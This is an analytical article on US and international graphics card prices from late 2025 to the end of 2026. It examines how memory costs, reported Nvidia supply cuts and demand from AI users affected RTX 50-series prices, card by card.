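Some American prices fell while others rose. In TechSpot's *The Best GPUs of 2026* (2026), a buying guide dated 29 November, the RTX 5090 cost $6,500, down from October's lowest price of $9,400. The RTX 5050, Nvidia's cheapest current card, had risen from $420 to $450. The guide put mainstream cards at $700 to $850 and said gamers were often paying two or three times the intended price. TechSpot's October figures support this for the RTX 5080 and RTX 5090, but excluding the RTX 5090, the average American card was only 58% above MSRP.

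The lowest prices at the end of November were sale offers. Kampman (2026), in *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week*, found that card for about $400 less than the lowest American price in October. The next cheapest RTX 5080 still cost hundreds of dollars more, so this discount doesn't show that RTX 5080 prices had fallen in general. Another offer from the same weekend, in *Grab this RTX 5070 for just $799* (Kampman, 2026), was the lowest price for an RTX 5070 in that sales season. It was almost the same as the lowest price in August and about $200 more than the lowest in July.

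Several GeForce cards were therefore cheaper going into December than at their October peak, but nearly all still cost far more than in the summer. The further cut in deliveries that Board Channels reported for November to January cannot explain any of the November price changes, most of which were falls. If Nvidia did make that cut, shops would probably notice it only when their stock ran down in the new year.

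## Mainstream GeForce cards: what dearer memory explains

The RTX 5060 Ti is sold with 8 GB of GDDR7 memory at an MSRP of $379, or with 16 GB at $429. Both versions use the same GPU. Higher GPU costs, freight costs or retail margins should raise both prices by a similar amount, while more expensive memory should raise the 16 GB card's price by about twice as much as the 8 GB card's. Comparing the two is therefore the best available test of how much memory contributed to the price rises.

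### The price of eight more gigabytes

| Lowest in-stock US price | 8 GB version | 16 GB version | Price of the extra 8 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSRP | $379 | $429 | $50 |
| November 2025 | $340 | $400 | $60 |
| February 2026 | $350 | $500 | $150 |
| April 2026 | $390 | $500 | $110 |
| July 2026 | $360 | $570 | $210 |
| August 2026 | $500 | $730 | $230 |

Between November and August, the price of the 8 GB version rose by $160 and that of the 16 GB version by $330, almost exactly twice as much. Memory costs alone could produce that ratio, but it was far from two for most of the year. By July the 16 GB version had risen by $170 and the 8 GB version by only $20. The 8 GB version then rose by another $140 in about six weeks.

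By August, the price of the 16 GB version had risen at least twice as much as that of the 8 GB version in all ten countries that TechSpot surveys. The increase was twice as large in Canada, about three times as large in Germany (€230 against €75) and more than four times as large in the United Kingdom (£220 against £50). The 16 GB version has only twice as much memory, so a ratio well above two means that memory costs were not the only reason the price gap widened. Either buyers were paying extra for the larger card, or sellers were accepting less for the smaller one.

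Both probably happened, and the larger card became scarce first. On 27 January, Wccftech's *Gamers Ditch GeForce RTX 5060 Ti 16 GB As Prices Skyrocket* described poor availability at major North American and European shops, with some asking more than $700, enough to buy an RTX 5070 Ti a month earlier. Prices varied widely. The lowest price PC Gamer found for the 16 GB version was $450, while the cheapest one at the American retailer B&H was $630.

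More expensive memory can hardly explain a $700 card in January. Club386's *Nvidia and AMD reportedly raise VRAM cost to graphics card makers* (2026) cites a Benchlife report that Nvidia told board partners on 16 January it would charge more for the memory in its bundles, and that insiders expected shop prices to rise within a few weeks. The cards on sale eleven days later must have contained memory bought at the old price. Sellers were charging more because cards were scarce, or because they expected the next delivery to cost more.

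Nvidia also had a reason to make fewer 16 GB cards, since the memory in each one could supply two 8 GB cards. TechSpot thought its February price data supported claims that Nvidia was prioritizing the 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti and the RTX 5070. Nvidia has not confirmed this. If the claims are right, part of the $150 that the extra 8 GB cost in February came from Nvidia's choice of which cards to build with the memory it had.

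### Why the 8 GB version was cheap until July

In July the cheapest 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti in the United States cost $360, 5% below MSRP, despite a memory shortage. In Germany, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, the price was the same as in November. TechSpot took this as a sign of very low demand.

Gamers had good reasons to avoid 8 GB cards. Tom's Hardware's *Best Graphics Cards for Gaming in 2026* (2026) calls 8 GB the bare minimum for the latest games at 1080p (1920 by 1080 pixels). It also found that 8 GB often isn't enough for frame generation, one of the main selling points of the RTX 50 series, which uses an AI model to insert extra frames between the ones the GPU has computed. The model takes up VRAM, so frame generation often fails when a game has already filled the card's memory.

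Low demand and reported priority in production would leave shops with plenty of stock bought at old prices. By July the 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti cost only $20 more than an RTX 5060 in the United States, and TechSpot had measured it as 17% faster at 1080p. The reviewers still didn't consider it a good product but wrote that it made more sense than ever.

The $360 price applied only to the cheapest offers. At Newegg, the median price of an 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti was already $470 in June, $91 above MSRP, according to the Tom's Hardware figures that Club386 reproduced. Many sellers were evidently asking much more than $360, even if few buyers were paying it.

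The cheap offers disappeared in August, when the lowest US price rose by 39% to $500. Across the ten countries, the price of the 8 GB version rose by 24%, slightly more than the 16 GB version's 22%, even though retailers had told TechSpot in July that their costs were rising less for cards with less memory. The 8 GB version's August jump therefore looks like several months of cost increases passed on at once. Buyers of the 16 GB version had been paying for those increases since the start of the year.

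Shops may have hastened the change by holding on to cards. *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported on 26 July that shops had begun stockpiling graphics cards because they expected memory to get even more expensive.

### A model of memory costs

In late 2025, before graphics card prices had moved much, TechSpot estimated how more expensive memory would affect them. Card makers and market data suggested that graphics memory normally cost $2.50 to $3 per GB, with GDDR7 slightly above GDDR6. At that price, the memory costs $40 to $50 on a 16 GB card and less than $25 on an 8 GB card.

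Buyers pay considerably more than that for it, because Nvidia adds its profit margin to the whole bundle of GPU and memory. TechSpot assumed a margin of 60% for GeForce. A margin is a share of the selling price, so if Nvidia keeps 60%, its costs make up the other 40%:

selling price = cost ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 2.5 × cost

Each extra dollar of memory therefore adds $2.50 to the price of the bundle, before board partners, distributors and shops add their own smaller margins. The RTX 5060 Ti's MSRPs fit this pattern. The second 8 GB cost Nvidia roughly $20 to $25 and raised the MSRP by $50.

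If GDDR7 triples from $3 to $9 per GB, the memory on a 16 GB card costs $96 more, which becomes $240 after Nvidia's margin. TechSpot put the final increase at $250 or more. The memory on a 12 GB card costs $72 more, which becomes $180 after Nvidia's margin and about $200 in the shop. By the same arithmetic, an 8 GB card would go up by about $125, so all three cards rise by about $16 per GB.

TechSpot also worked out prices for smaller increases in memory costs. If memory cost 50% more than normal, the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti would sell for nearly $500 and the RTX 5070 for about $600. If memory cost twice as much as normal, they would sell for about $550 and $650.

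These estimates let us work out the rise in memory prices from the price of each card. The 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti cost $500 in February and $570 in July, which would mean that memory prices had risen by about half by February and roughly doubled by July. The RTX 5070 cost $550 in February, its MSRP, and $600 in July, which would mean no increase by February and an increase of half by July. Both cards use GDDR7, so these results can't both be right. Until July, something other than memory was holding down the price of the RTX 5070 or pushing up the price of the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti.

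In August the two cards finally agreed. Each cost about $50 more than the model gives for a tripling of memory prices.

### Dividing the markup by the memory

TechSpot noticed in August that the dollar increases on GeForce cards broadly followed their memory capacity, and concluded that the tripling it had modelled had happened. The following table uses its US prices for that month to show how many dollars above MSRP each card cost per gigabyte of VRAM.

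| Card | VRAM | MSRP | US price, August 2026 | Above MSRP | Above MSRP, per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5050 | 8 GB | $249 | $300 | $51 | $6 |
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | $299 | $450 | $151 | $19 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 8 GB | 8 GB | $379 | $500 | $121 | $15 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16 GB | 16 GB | $429 | $730 | $301 | $19 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $549 | $800 | $251 | $21 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $749 | $1,050 | $301 | $19 |
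| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $1,550 | $551 | $34 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $4,900 | $2,901 | $91 |
| Radeon RX 9060 XT 16 GB | 16 GB | $349 | $460 | $111 | $7 |
| Radeon RX 9070 | 16 GB | $549 | $630 | $81 | $5 |
| Radeon RX 9070 XT | 16 GB | $599 | $750 | $151 | $9 |

From the RTX 5060 to the RTX 5070 Ti, the markup is $15 to $21 per GB, close to or a little above the model's $16. The 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti and the RTX 5070 Ti, which also has 16 GB, both cost $301 more than MSRP, even though their MSRPs are $320 apart. If sellers had exploited a shortage by marking up every card by the same percentage as the RTX 5060 Ti, the RTX 5070 Ti would have cost about $525 more than MSRP.

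The RTX 5080 and RTX 5090 are far above the range because short supply and, for the RTX 5090, demand from AI buyers also raised their prices. AMD's cards are below it, partly because they use GDDR6 and AMD works with different margins. The RTX 5050 also uses GDDR6, and its markup per GB in August was similar to that of AMD's cards.

The pattern is even more consistent when measured from November's prices instead of MSRP. The RTX 5060, both versions of the RTX 5060 Ti and the RTX 5070 Ti had all risen by $20 to $21 per GB. The RTX 5070 had risen by $27 per GB because it also lost an unusually deep November discount of about $70.

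The pattern is much weaker in other places and at other times, so the even figures in the table are partly due to the month and country they cover. TechSpot's averages for all ten countries are about $7 per GB for the 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti, $14 for the 16 GB version and the RTX 5070, and $21 for the RTX 5070 Ti. In July, the American figures for the same five cards ranged from minus $2 to $13. Newegg's median prices don't fit the pattern neatly either, and Club386 found some relationship between memory capacity and price increases but "not a clean correlation".

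Demand from people who run AI models on their own PCs could also produce a markup that grows with memory. These buyers want as much VRAM as they can afford, because the model has to fit into it, and they would pay more for each gigabyte even if Nvidia's own costs had not changed. Tom's Hardware gives this demand as the reason the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti had reached about $800 by October. It can't be the main explanation for the RTX 5060, whose markup per GB was just as high, because few people would choose an 8 GB card to run AI models.

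Nvidia's memory costs also can't be worked out from the card prices. In July Khan reported a price of $60 to $70 for a 3 GB chip of GDDR7, or $20 to $23 per GB. That is about seven times the normal price in TechSpot's model, but a little more than three times would be enough to explain August's card prices at Nvidia's full margin. If Nvidia paid seven times as much and applied its usual margin, the cards should have gone up by more than $40 per GB.

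Two explanations would reconcile the figures. Nvidia may have been buying the 2 GB chips in most of its cards much more cheaply under long-term contracts, in which case it earned more on each card than before. Or it may have passed on the extra cost without its usual margin, which would have added $17 to $20 per GB, close to what the table shows, and left its earnings per card about the same in dollars. TechSpot asked the major GPU companies about memory costs in late 2025, and none would comment.

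Other graphics card costs may have risen too. PC Gamer lists freight, import duties, insurance, warranty claims and currency conversion among them. Most of these don't depend on the amount of memory, so they would have raised the price of an 8 GB card nearly as much as that of a 16 GB card with the same GPU. US prices for the two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti suggest there was no large increase of that kind.

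More expensive memory is enough on its own to explain American prices for these mainstream cards in August, though the production cut may also have contributed. Sellers can pass on a cost increase in full only if buyers can't buy for less elsewhere, and smaller deliveries would have made it easier to clear the old stock that had kept prices down until July.

### The RTX 5050, 5060 and 5070 to the end of 2026

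| Lowest US price found | RTX 5050 | RTX 5060 | RTX 5070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $250 | $290 | $480 |
| February 2026 | $260 | $300 | $550 |
| April 2026 | $290 | $330 | $630 |
| July 2026 | $290 | $340 | $600 |
| August 2026 | $300 | $450 | $800 |
| End of November 2026 | $450 | $460 | $799 |

(The first five rows are from TechSpot's surveys. In the last row, the RTX 5050 and 5060 prices are from TechSpot's buying guide and the RTX 5070 price is a sale offer.)

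The RTX 5060's price rose slowly until July, then jumped $110 in August. Tom's Hardware's *GeForce RTX 50-series GPU prices spike as much as 39%* reported that the card's median price at Newegg rose 27% between June and August. The price has hardly changed since. Tom's Hardware put the midpoint of the card's prices at about $470 in October. Mears (2026), in *Are Any Nvidia GPUs Really Affordable In 2026?*, found it for $449.99 on 7 November, $150 above MSRP, and called it the closest thing to an affordable Nvidia card.

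The RTX 5050 followed two months later. Its lowest American price rose from $310 in September to $420 in October, according to TechSpot, which left it 68% above MSRP. In most of the other countries it rose only slightly that month. Memory costs much the same wherever a card is sold, so the American jump must have had a more local cause. One possible cause is the RTX 5060's price increase in August, which left no other new GeForce card between $310 and $450. Sellers could then raise the RTX 5050's price a long way before buyers had a better alternative from Nvidia.

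By the end of November that gap had closed. In TechSpot's guide the RTX 5050 cost only $10 less than the RTX 5060, although their MSRPs are $50 apart. The RTX 5050's price was then above MSRP by about $25 per GB of memory, a larger markup than any of the mainstream cards had in August, even though it uses an older type of memory.

The RTX 5070 was still a bargain in July, when it averaged only 6% above true MSRP across the ten countries and TechSpot considered it the best option in Nvidia's lineup. A month later, its price had risen by a third in the United States. The price was still climbing in October. Kampman (2026), in *Get the cheapest RTX 5070 around this Black Friday*, found none below $839 on 27 November, and the $799 offer appeared two days later.

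Memory costs have also brought the prices of faster and slower cards closer together. The RTX 5070 is faster than the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti and has an MSRP $120 higher, but it has 4 GB less memory. In July the US price difference was only $30. It widened to $70 in August, but by October Tom's Hardware put both cards at around $800. The RTX 5060 Ti was worth that much to someone who wanted to run AI models, but Tom's Hardware thought it far too expensive for its gaming performance.

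The 8 GB version has become cheaper. Kampman (2026), in *This $479 RTX 5060 Ti 8GB gives you a big step up*, reported an offer on 24 November that was $21 below August's lowest price and only slightly above the price of an RTX 5060. If the 16 GB version still cost about $800 then, the extra 8 GB cost over $300, more than in August. This figure is rough because it compares a sale offer with a midpoint.

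### What $300 and $500 buy

In November 2025, buyers could get an RTX 5060 for less than $300. TechSpot reported a lowest US price of $290, and PC Gamer listed a Cyber Monday offer of $279 at Walmart. TechSpot's buying guide from that season recommended two other cards under $300, the 8 GB Radeon RX 9060 XT and Intel's Arc B580.

A year later, every new RTX 50 card in TechSpot's guide costs more than $300. The guide lists the Arc B570, Intel's cheapest current gaming card, at $290. PC Gamer's list had it at $200. Tom's Hardware measured the B570 at an average of just over 60 frames per second at 1080p in games without ray tracing, a demanding way of computing light and reflections. The RTX 5050 was only a few frames faster. But Tom's Hardware also found serious faults with Arc cards in popular games, including *Fortnite*, and Intel fixed them only after the site reported them.

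A $500 budget used to cover an RTX 5070 with 12 GB of memory, which cost $480. A buyer who cared more about memory than speed could get the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti and have $100 left. At the end of November 2026, the same budget covered only an RTX 5060 for $460 or an 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti on a temporary offer for $479.

The loss in performance is large. Across the 19 games that Tom's Hardware tests, the RTX 5070 averages about 104 frames per second at 1080p and the RTX 5060 about 64. Someone who waited a year to spend $500 would therefore get roughly 60% of the RTX 5070's speed with an RTX 5060, or about 70% with the 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti. Both cards also have 4 GB less memory than the RTX 5070.

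## RTX 5070 Ti and RTX 5080: what reduced supply explains

The RTX 5070 Ti ($749 MSRP) and RTX 5080 ($999) are the two cards below the RTX 5090 in Nvidia's range. Both use the GB203 GPU and have 16 GB of GDDR7. By August 2026, more expensive memory was enough to explain the RTX 5070 Ti's US price. But the card had already reached $1,000 in February, when most cards in shops still contained memory bought at the old price. The obvious alternative explanation is a sharp cut in supply, which people in the trade had been describing since January.

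### The January reports and the replies

In mid-January, TechSpot reported that Nvidia had "essentially killed off" the RTX 5070 Ti. TechSpot's reviewers had asked board partners for cards to compare, and none could provide any. Asus, Nvidia's largest board partner, said it had given the card "end of life" status because of the shortage and would make no more. It said the same about the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti.

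TechSpot then asked retailers in Australia. Nobody had told them that the RTX 5070 Ti was ending, but they could no longer buy it from board partners or distributors. They expected this to last at least until the end of March. They could get only the 8 GB cards in reasonable quantities. Windows Central linked the news to December's rumour of a 30 to 40% cut in RTX 50 output.

Nvidia replied that it continued "to ship all GeForce SKUs" (models), according to HotHardware's *ASUS, Gigabyte And NVIDIA Clarify GeForce RTX 5070 Ti*. Asus first told TechSpot that it was "streamlining some models" because GPUs were scarce, but a few hours later said it had not discontinued either card. Its *Public Statement to Clarify Recent Reports* blamed "incomplete information" from one of its own PR representatives and acknowledged that the memory shortage had temporarily affected production and restocking.

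In PC Gamer's *Asus and MSI have now both clarified the RTX 5070 Ti*, MSI said it had "no plan to EoL [end-of-life] anything". PC Gamer's contacts at Asus said the company's Europe, Middle East and Africa team had not previously heard of any such plan. PC Gamer still expected the two 16 GB cards to "feel like dead cards for a while", because production was so limited and the available cards would probably go to companies that build complete PCs.

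None of these denials contradicts the claim that supply had collapsed, because a company can keep a model on sale while making very few cards. When Asus issued its statement, TweakTown found the most popular RTX 5070 Ti models out of stock at Newegg. The evidence for a sharp cut is still weaker than the headlines suggested. It consists of a statement that Asus withdrew, the experience of some Australian retailers and out-of-stock listings at one American shop, and nobody published figures for how many cards were supplied.

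Zotac, a smaller board partner, was more pessimistic than Asus or MSI. On 27 January, its Korean branch told customers about changes to its reward points in a notice that 3DTested reproduced in translation. According to DLCompare's *Zotac warns market turmoil could endanger graphics card manufacturers*, Zotac warned in the notice that memory supply "will not be sufficient", that GPU shipments would also fall, and that some models might be unavailable for a long time. Zotac had a reason to stress how bad things were, because it was justifying less generous terms to its customers, but its warning fits what the Australian retailers had described two weeks earlier.

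### Why Nvidia might cut this card

Eddie Lin, Gigabyte's chief executive, gave a possible reason in an interview that HotHardware quoted. Lin said Nvidia calculates how much revenue each part of its range earns per gigabyte of memory, then makes fewer of the cards that earn less per gigabyte. In Lin's example, a $400 card with 8 GB earns $50 per gigabyte, and a $500 card with 16 GB earns about $32.

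Dividing each card's MSRP by its memory gives a rough version of this ranking. The 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti comes last of the GDDR7 cards, at $27 per gigabyte, which would explain a cut. The RTX 5070 Ti, at $47, is level with the RTX 5070 and the 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti, both of which Nvidia was reportedly favouring. Lin's rule therefore singles out the RTX 5070 Ti only in comparison with the RTX 5080, which has the same GPU and the same amount of memory but sells at $62 per gigabyte.

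PC Gamer thought it would make sense for Nvidia to favour the RTX 5080 for this reason, although gamers had generally preferred the cards just above and below it in the range. TechSpot doubted that the explanation was so simple, because the RTX 5080 was also extremely expensive in January and new deliveries looked even more expensive.

### Prices from November to August

The table includes the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti, which has the same amount and type of memory as the RTX 5070 Ti. If only memory costs were raising prices, both cards' prices should rise by about the same dollar amount, keeping the gap between them near $320.

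| Lowest in-stock US price | RTX 5060 Ti 16 GB | RTX 5070 Ti | RTX 5080 | Gap between RTX 5060 Ti 16 GB and RTX 5070 Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSRP | $429 | $749 | $999 | $320 |
| November 2025 | $400 | $730 | $980 | $330 |
| Mid-January 2026 | $460 | $830 | – | $370 |
| February 2026 | $500 | $1,000 | $1,400 | $500 |
| April 2026 | $500 | $990 | $1,300 | $490 |
| July 2026 | $570 | $960 | $1,250 | $390 |
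| August 2026 | $730 | $1,050 | $1,550 | $320 |

(All prices are from TechSpot.)

The price gap between the RTX 5070 Ti and the RTX 5060 Ti widened by $170 between November and February. It closed again by August as the RTX 5060 Ti's price rose and the RTX 5070 Ti's stayed near $1,000.

Most of the widening came in the few weeks after TechSpot's report. News that a popular card was disappearing may have led some Americans to buy sooner, which would have made the last cheap cards sell out faster. In Australia, the RTX 5070 Ti had already reached about A$1,400 by mid-January and cost the same in February.

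### The same memory, a different rise

Across the ten countries TechSpot covered, the price of the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti rose by the equivalent of about $80 between November and February, while the price of the RTX 5070 Ti, which also has 16 GB, rose by about $190. More expensive memory can therefore explain at most $80 of the RTX 5070 Ti's increase, so other causes account for at least $110, or nearly 60%. TechSpot also concluded that VRAM costs alone could not explain the increase.

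Judging by the other GeForce cards, $80 looks like a reasonable figure for 16 GB of memory. The 8 GB cards rose by about $40 on average and the 12 GB RTX 5070 by about $70, so the usual increase was $5 to $6 per gigabyte. The RTX 5070 Ti, however, rose by about $12 per gigabyte.

If anything, $80 overstates the contribution of memory, because Asus had described the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti as in short supply too. Scarcity would then explain part of that card's price increase. AMD's 16 GB cards, which TechSpot believed had escaped comparable supply cuts, rose by only $40 to $50, but they use cheaper GDDR6 memory, so they can't replace the RTX 5060 Ti in this comparison.

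The price of the RTX 5070 Ti rose by more than that of the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti in all ten countries. The clearest case is Australia, where the well-stocked 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti rose by A$35 and the RTX 5070 Ti, which retailers could not restock, rose by A$200.

### Margins, old stock and the RTX 5080

The two cards' price increases were much closer in percentage terms, at 21% for the RTX 5060 Ti and 25% for the RTX 5070 Ti. If sellers raised all their prices by about 21%, the RTX 5070 Ti would have gone up by about $160 anyway, leaving only $30 to explain.

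TechSpot's later surveys give this objection some support. In April, all three of Nvidia's 16 GB cards cost 23% more than true MSRP on average. In July, the premiums were 22% for the RTX 5060 Ti, about 20% for the RTX 5070 Ti and 18% for the RTX 5080. TechSpot (2026) described this as apparently the going rate for a 16 GB Nvidia card.

But a higher memory cost would not normally raise both cards' prices by the same percentage. Two cards with the same memory should rise by the same dollar amount unless their margins differ, and here the margins would have to differ greatly. In TechSpot's model of memory costs, Nvidia's 60% margin turns an extra dollar of memory cost into a $2.50 price increase. For that increase to be 2.4 times as large on the RTX 5070 Ti, Nvidia would need a margin of about 83% on the card.

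AMD's prices are also evidence against a general rule that prices rise by more on expensive cards. The Radeon RX 9070 XT has an MSRP $250 above that of the 16 GB RX 9060 XT, yet both rose by about $50 on average up to February. In the United States, however, the RX 9070 XT rose by $120 and the cheaper card by $50. So larger margins on expensive cards may account for some of the $110, but probably not most of it.

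Shops also raised prices on cards they already had. Retailers told TechSpot that the RTX 5070 Ti cards on sale in February had shipped months earlier. As the cheapest cards sold out, the remaining ones became more expensive. Memory costs are an even weaker explanation for these increases, since the cards shipped before those costs rose. Much of the extra money probably went to shops and distributors instead of Nvidia. But a shop can raise the price of old stock only if its competitors don't have cheaper cards to sell, so the increases still suggest a shortage.

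The RTX 5080's price increase is harder to explain by a supply cut aimed at the RTX 5070 Ti. The RTX 5080 remained in production, and TechSpot had heard that its supply was less restricted, yet its average price also rose by 25%. In the United States it rose by 43%, compared with 37% for the RTX 5070 Ti.

The averages are equal, but the increases differed by region. In seven of the ten countries, including Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia, the RTX 5070 Ti rose by a larger percentage than the RTX 5080, as one would expect if its supply had fallen further. The exceptions were the United States, Canada and Brazil. Something particular to the Americas seems to have raised the RTX 5080's price there, but the cause can't be identified from TechSpot's prices.

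Even the less restricted card was scarce. Early in the year, Tom's Hardware described both cards as "in poor supply at any reasonable price". Some people who could not find an RTX 5070 Ti may also have bought an RTX 5080 instead, so a cut in supply of the first could have raised the price of the second. Reduced supply therefore remains the best explanation for more than half of the RTX 5070 Ti's first price rise. It is much less certain how much of that came from a decision about this particular card and how much from a general shortage of Nvidia's faster cards.

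### Why the price stalled near $1,000

The RTX 5070 Ti then stayed just under $1,000 in the United States for five months, even though few new cards were arriving. TechSpot reported in April that interest "fell off a cliff" once the card reached that price. An RTX 5080 had sold for the same price in November, and AMD's RX 9070 XT was much cheaper.

Reduced supply raises prices only while enough people are willing to pay more. Many gamers would buy an RTX 5070 Ti at $730, but apparently so few would at $1,000 that even a small supply of new cards could meet demand. TechSpot gave no sales figures for the card, so it's unclear how many buyers dropped out or at what price between those two.

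Weak demand brought the price of the better-supplied 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti back down to MSRP, but the RTX 5070 Ti still cost about 20% more than true MSRP in July. The reported supply cut may therefore have done as much to keep the RTX 5070 Ti's price up in spring as to raise it in winter.

The resistance near $1,000 was still visible in August. Retailers had said that 16 GB GeForce cards cost them 10 to 15% more. The American price of the RTX 5070 Ti rose by 9%, about the minimum expected if shops passed the increase on, while the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti rose by 28%. Tom's Hardware's median Newegg price for the RTX 5070 Ti was $1,100 in both June and August, while its median for the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti rose from $570 to $805. TechSpot described the RTX 5070 Ti's increases as "heavily front-loaded". Its buyers had been paying a scarcity premium since winter, and by August higher memory costs had replaced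 that premium without adding much to the price.

This is mainly an American result. Over all ten countries, the RTX 5070 Ti's price rose 17% in August, to about $330 (44%) above true MSRP. The 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti was about $230 (53%) above. Memory therefore still doesn't explain roughly $100 of the RTX 5070 Ti's markup, compared with about $55 in July and $75 in April.

### Supply and prices to the end of the year

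Asus was right that the RTX 5070 Ti had not disappeared. TechSpot found it in stock in all ten countries it checked in February, April, July and August, though one card at one shop was enough for a country to count. In April, TechSpot still reported very few new deliveries. By July, retailers could quote a new purchase price for 16 GB GeForce cards, which suggests they could order some, and in August Newegg had enough listings for Tom's Hardware to calculate a median. Supply had probably improved since January, but no published delivery figures show by how much.

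In autumn the shortage moved to the RTX 5080. TechSpot wrote at the start of November that, with the RTX 5090 very scarce, the RTX 5080 had in effect become Nvidia's top gaming card, and that this had raised its price. *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026) reported on 29 October that stock was limited and that the card now cost more than the RTX 5090 had at launch. TechSpot's lowest American price for October was higher, at about $2,200. Even at $2,000, the RTX 5080 cost 29% more than in August, while the average card in TechSpot's surveys, excluding the RTX 5090, rose by about 18% over the same period.

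Leaked price lists from China pointed to further increases in November. Leong (2026), in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, reported that the board partner Colorful would add $380 to $450 to the price of the RTX 5080 but only $150 to that of the RTX 5070 Ti. The two cards have the same GPU and amount of memory, and the RTX 5080's slightly faster memory can hardly account for a difference of at least $230. If the list is genuine, Colorful based the RTX 5080's increase on what it thought buyers would pay.

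A week later, TechRadar's *Nvidia GPU price hike rumor* described even larger increases at MSI, of up to about $1,200 for the RTX 5080 and $600 for the RTX 5070 Ti. TechRadar called these worst cases and calculated that they could raise the cards' prices to around $3,000 and $2,000, which implies that the RTX 5070 Ti was already selling for about $1,400. The 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti cost about $800 in October, so the price gap between it and the RTX 5070 Ti would have grown to around $600, wider than in February. These two prices are approximate and come from different sources, but a gap that large would mean that the RTX 5070 Ti had again become much more expensive than its memory accounts for.

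The threatened price increases had not reached the cheapest offers by the end of November. On 29 November, Kampman found an RTX 5080 for $1,799, about $250 more than the cheapest one in August and $800 more than MSRP.

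## RTX 5090: a gaming card priced by AI buyers

The RTX 5090 is the fastest GeForce card and the only desktop model in the RTX 50 series with 32 GB of memory. Its MSRP is $1,999, but the cheapest one in the United States cost $4,900 by August 2026 and reached $9,400 in October. Reviewers mostly attribute these prices to people buying the card for AI work instead of games. The prices fit that explanation well, but the reviewers base it on the card's capabilities and price, not on sales figures.

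### Prices from November 2025 to the end of 2026

| | Lowest US price | Above the $1,999 MSRP | Above true MSRP, ten countries | Multiple of the RTX 5080's US price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch (MSRP) | $1,999 | – | – | 2.0 |
| November 2025 | $2,500 | 25% | – | 2.6 |
| February 2026 | $3,500 | 75% | about 65% | 2.5 |
| April 2026 | $3,700 | 85% | – | 2.8 |
| July 2026 | $3,980 | 99% | 94% | 3.2 |
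| August 2026 | $4,900 | 145% | 136% | 3.2 |
| October 2026 | $9,400 | 370% | – | 4.3 |
| End of November 2026 | $6,500 | 225% | – | 3.6 |

(Prices are from TechSpot's surveys and, in the last row, its buying guide. The last multiple uses a sale offer for the RTX 5080.)

The RTX 5090 was getting more expensive before memory costs affected the rest of the market. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*, the cheapest RTX 5090 cost $2,250 in the United States and €2,249 in Germany at the start of September 2025. By November, when most graphics cards were at their cheapest, TechSpot's lowest prices for it were $2,500 and €2,600. Bendle found that the card had never sold below its launch price.

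The shortage also began before The Information's report of 5 February. In January, TechRadar (2026) noted that American retailers had no RTX 5090 stock of their own left to ship. Windows Central found only third-party sellers on Newegg and Amazon, and a handful of cards nationwide at Micro Center stores, for in-person collection. Windows Central was sure that December's rumours of a 40% production cut had set off a rush on the remaining stock. If so, the expectation of a cut helped to raise the card's price, but the increase between September and November came before those rumours.

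In August, the lowest RTX 5090 price rose 16% to 24% in all ten countries TechSpot (2026) surveyed. No other GeForce card's price rose so evenly across countries. The RTX 5070 went up 3% in the Philippines and 35% in India. Old stock had protected buyers of other cards in some countries, but shops probably had little old RTX 5090 stock anywhere.

On 31 December 2025, *Get ready for the $5090 5090* (Beschizza, 2025) relayed a forecast that the RTX 5090's price would reach about $5,000 in 2026. It reached $5,090 around 1 September, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). In Germany, the cheapest RTX 5090 cost over €5,200 by 11 September, about two and a half times Nvidia's own price of €2,099, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026).

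Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*, published on 14 September, reported that American retailers' own stock had almost run out again in less than a week. The cheapest remaining card on Newegg cost $6,449, from a seller rated 2.8 out of 5. The cheapest on Amazon cost $6,395, from a seller whose recent reviews included complaints about orders that never arrived. Other sellers were asking up to $9,500.

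Prices from mid-September on are therefore less reliable than earlier prices. A few resellers were setting them, and an asking price of $9,500 doesn't mean anyone paid it. The increase up to August is better evidence of what buyers would pay.

### How much of the increase was memory

Memory costs appear to explain only part of the RTX 5090's price increase, even though its 32 GB of GDDR7 should make them a bigger factor than for any other GeForce card. TechSpot (2026) pointed out in February that the RTX 5090 had risen by about $800 on average since November, while the 12 GB RTX 5070 had risen by only about $70. At the RTX 5070's rate per gigabyte, the RTX 5090 would have risen by about $190.

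The gap had widened by August. Since November, US prices for most mainstream GeForce cards had risen by $20 to $21 per gigabyte of memory. At that rate, the 32 GB RTX 5090 would have risen by about $650, but it had risen by $2,400.

Even a much higher estimate of memory costs doesn't explain the full price increase. Suppose Nvidia paid the $60 to $70 per 3 GB chip that Khan reported in July and added its full 60% margin. The memory would then have added roughly $1,400 to $1,600 to the price, leaving at least $800 of the increase unexplained in August. By October, the card cost $6,900 more than in November 2025, and this estimate would explain less than a quarter of that increase.

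### Why AI users want the card

An AI language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which the GPU reads to generate each word. If they don't all fit in VRAM, the computer has to keep some in its much slower main memory, and the model slows down badly.

The memory a model needs depends on how precisely the computer stores each parameter. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB at 16 bits per parameter, 30 GB at 8 bits and 15 GB at 4 bits, with some loss of quality at lower precision. It also needs a few more gigabytes for the text it is processing. The 4-bit version therefore fits easily on an RTX 5090, but a 16 GB card would have too little memory left for the text.

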